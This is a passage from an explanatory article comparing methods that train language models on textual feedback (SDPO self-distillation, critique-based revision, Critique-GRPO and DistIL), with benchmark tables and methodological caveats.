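3. The same model receives the question again, with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token and calculates how likely it would now be to choose each possible next token.
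4. Training moves the model's original probabilities, calculated without the feedback, towards the revised ones.

The model without feedback is the "student" and the model with feedback is the "teacher". For a question x, an answer y and feedback f, training minimizes

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where π_θ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q. The update treats the teacher as fixed. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

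In one example, Qwen3-8B is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n," which clarifies the request more than it corrects an error. The teacher is not given a corrected version, but it agrees with most of the answer and disagrees mainly where the range has to change.

Each possible token gets its own advantage, log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the advantage is about −1.4. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. GRPO would have given every token in the function the same penalty.

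SDPO needs little extra computation, because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one, but it does need a stable teacher. When the teacher changed as quickly as the student, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. With a slowly changing teacher, accuracy reached about 50%.

### What SDPO gained, and from which feedback

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The models appear to have trained on the same 131 problems, using half of the unit tests for feedback and all of them for scoring. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is fair because both had the same access, but the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without such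 training, is much less meaningful.

SDPO can also work without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, the teacher's only extra information was a correct answer that the model had written in another attempt. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though it did worse in three of the ten combinations of model and task. Some of its advantage therefore does not come from error messages.

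Hübotter and colleagues varied the information the teacher received for the programming problems. The table gives the accuracy of the teacher's own answers before training and the student's accuracy after up to 60 steps of training with that teacher.

| What the teacher reads | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Test output, such as an error message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
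| Both sources | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both sources and the student's own attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the test output to the correct solutions raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points, even though it barely changed the teacher's. One likely reason is that when the model fails every attempt at a problem, there is no correct solution to put in the prompt, but there is still an error message. The standard prompt includes the test output only when there is no correct solution.

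Including the student's attempt in the teacher's prompt was harmful. The teacher stuck too closely to the attempt, and its answers produced the same test output as the student's 30% of the time, up from 10%. In a similar result without training, Han and colleagues found that detailed feedback helped GPT-4o more when it wrote a new solution than when it edited the old one.

The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO outperformed GRPO by a wide margin with the bigger Qwen3 models and a small margin with the smaller ones, but it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

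In a final experiment, Hübotter and colleagues compared training a model on feedback with keeping the feedback in its prompt. They took nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of any success in 64 attempts, and allowed each method up to 2,750 attempts per problem. Resampling found a solution in 41.5% of runs. Keeping past feedback in the prompt did worse, at 35.6%, perhaps because the prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts and the oldest messages had to be dropped. Updating the model with SDPO after each batch of attempts did best, at 53.2%. The set of problems was small and included only those that at least one method solved.

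### Learning from the corrected answer, or from the critique

A model in use can often get error messages, but usually not a reviewer's comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore study how comments given during training can improve a model's first answer. Rewarding the model over two rounds, with a critique in between, mostly taught it to revise. They propose two alternatives.

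The first is also a form of self-distillation, but it uses the revised answer instead of rescoring the old one. The model answers a question x₀, reads a critique and writes a revision y₁. Training then makes y₁ more or less likely as a response to the question alone, in proportion to

A = R(y₁) − average reward of the first answers

Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right and the critiques make every revision right. Subtracting the average reward of the first answers gives each revision an advantage of 0.75, but subtracting the average reward of the revisions, as GRPO would, gives zero, so the model would learn nothing from the critiques.

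The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside the usual reward. This gives the model something to learn from even when all its answers fail.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of first answers, produced without feedback. All figures are percentages except those for stories, which a model scored from 1 to 10.

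| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critique and revision | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Short stories | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

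The gains are very large on puzzles but modest on math. Song and colleagues point out that the puzzle tests closely resemble the training problems. The critic is also a much larger model than the learner, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge in its critiques, which the reward-only version did not receive.

Self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 when the critique was replaced with one sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. With ordinary two-round rewards on Knights and Knaves, full critiques and one-sentence verdicts led to similar first answers, so the critique's content helped only if the training method carried it over to the first attempt.

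### Three critiques of problems a model keeps failing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compare three levels of detail in a method called Critique-GRPO, which first appeared in 2025. They began with models that had already gone through GRPO and collected the training problems that each model still got wrong in all four attempts. The model then revised its answers after one of three critiques:

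- a verdict that the solution is incorrect;
- the same verdict with the correct final answer;
- a step-by-step evaluation by GPT-4o that ends in a verdict.

The table shows how many of the failed problems each model solved in at least one revision.

| Model | Problems it kept failing | Verdict | Verdict and answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
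| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

Step-by-step critiques did far better, even though GPT-4o produced a usable one for only 50% to 66% of the wrong answers. Surprisingly, the correct answer hardly helped, even though a model could have copied it and passed the automatic check. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without reasoning gives little guidance, but the models may also have been poor at using the information in the prompt.

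The paper's sample critique shows why the step-by-step result is hard to interpret. In a problem about a sphere inside a cone, the student's formula for the sphere's radius uses the cone's height instead of its slant height. The critique identifies the step containing the error but wrongly attributes the error to ignoring a condition about equal areas. It then describes a correct method and gives the final answer, 7/25. A model could use that method and answer to solve the problem without learning what was wrong with its formula.

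Critique-GRPO uses these revisions in training. When all the first answers to a question are wrong, the model revises them using critiques. Training adds a small selection of the revisions to the group, preferring correct ones, and gives extra weight to correct steps that the model would rarely have written on its own. These are the average scores on eight tests of math, science and general knowledge:

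| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two reward-only methods | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| With verdicts | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| With verdicts and answers | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| With step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

More detailed feedback helped both models, but a verdict and another attempt already produced over 40% of the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, adding one randomly chosen revision after a step-by-step critique raised the average by only 0.6 points. Preferring correct revisions added 0.7 points, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar steps added 3.1.

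The averages also depend heavily on two small competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, which have 40 and 30 problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 11 more problems solved on these two sets account for more than four-fifths of the 4.4-point gain from step-by-step critiques. The paper treats its differences as statistically significant, but the evidence from the larger tests is much weaker than the averages suggest.

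The critic may not need to be stronger than the model being trained. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it critiqued its own answers during training, almost the same as when GPT-4o critiqued them.

### When the teacher leads the student astray

Self-distillation assumes that the model does better with feedback than without it. A false alarm, such as the mistaken comment about Liz's peaches, can make the teacher favor a wrong answer. Training on such a comment makes the model more likely to make the same mistake on other problems, while a refiner that follows it gets only one answer wrong.

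Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, formally state the assumption that the teacher's average reward is at least as high as the student's. They then prove that a student can get worse even when it learns from a better teacher.

The example in the paper that proposes the DistIL objective has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two columns show, to a first approximation, the result of a small step (size 0.1) with SDPO's objective and with DistIL.

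| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after SDPO step | Student after DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

SDPO's update depends on the ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each answer. The student is nine times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer, so the update sharply lowers the probability of that answer. Most of the lost probability moves to the bad answer, because the student already gave it half the time, and the average reward falls.

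DistIL minimizes −Σ q log p, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. In this example, its step moves each of the student's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, so the student's average reward rises by a tenth of the difference between the teacher's and its own. DAgger is an older imitation learning method in which an expert gives advice on the situations that the learner actually gets into.

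The example concerns single steps. A student trained until it matched this fixed teacher would reach 0.325 with either objective. In SDPO, however, the teacher is a version of the student and changes with it, so a temporary decline could affect later feedback. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues used a different measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Agrawal and colleagues' result also covers.

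They also object that SDPO evaluates each token only by the disagreement at that position. If an early choice causes problems later, SDPO attributes them to the later tokens. DistIL attributes some of the later disagreement to the earlier choice.

SDPO has worked despite these problems. In Agrawal and colleagues' own tests on science questions with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 71.1%, SDPO 73.0% and DistIL 76.1%. On LiveCodeBench, they scored 40.5%, 46.7% and 48.2%, respectively. SDPO was less effective when used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 738 very hard math problems, with worked solutions as feedback. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 49.6% after training with SDPO, slightly below the untrained model's 50.3%, while DistIL reached 55.3%. GRPO had no effect because the model never got a training problem right.

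### Is it the diagnosis or the extra text?

Longer critiques don't necessarily improve training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced step-by-step critiques averaging 683 tokens with more detailed ones averaging 2,079, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score fell from 47.1 to 46.0. Accuracy also matters, since training deteriorated when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions.

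But the comparison that favors detailed feedback is between those 683 tokens and a seven-token verdict, and the longer text can include a method and an answer as well as a diagnosis. Song and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because a full critique differs from their one-sentence verdict in both length and content. Hübotter and colleagues varied the sources of feedback but not the parts of an error message, so the 5.7-point gain from test output could come from the error's name, its line number or the failing input.

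A cleaner experiment would train three copies of a model on the same failed programs. The first would get the full error message, and the second would get the same message without the error's name. The third would get an equally long message from an unrelated failure, along with the correct verdict. Comparing the first two copies would measure what the name adds, and the third would show how much of the benefit comes from the verdict alone.
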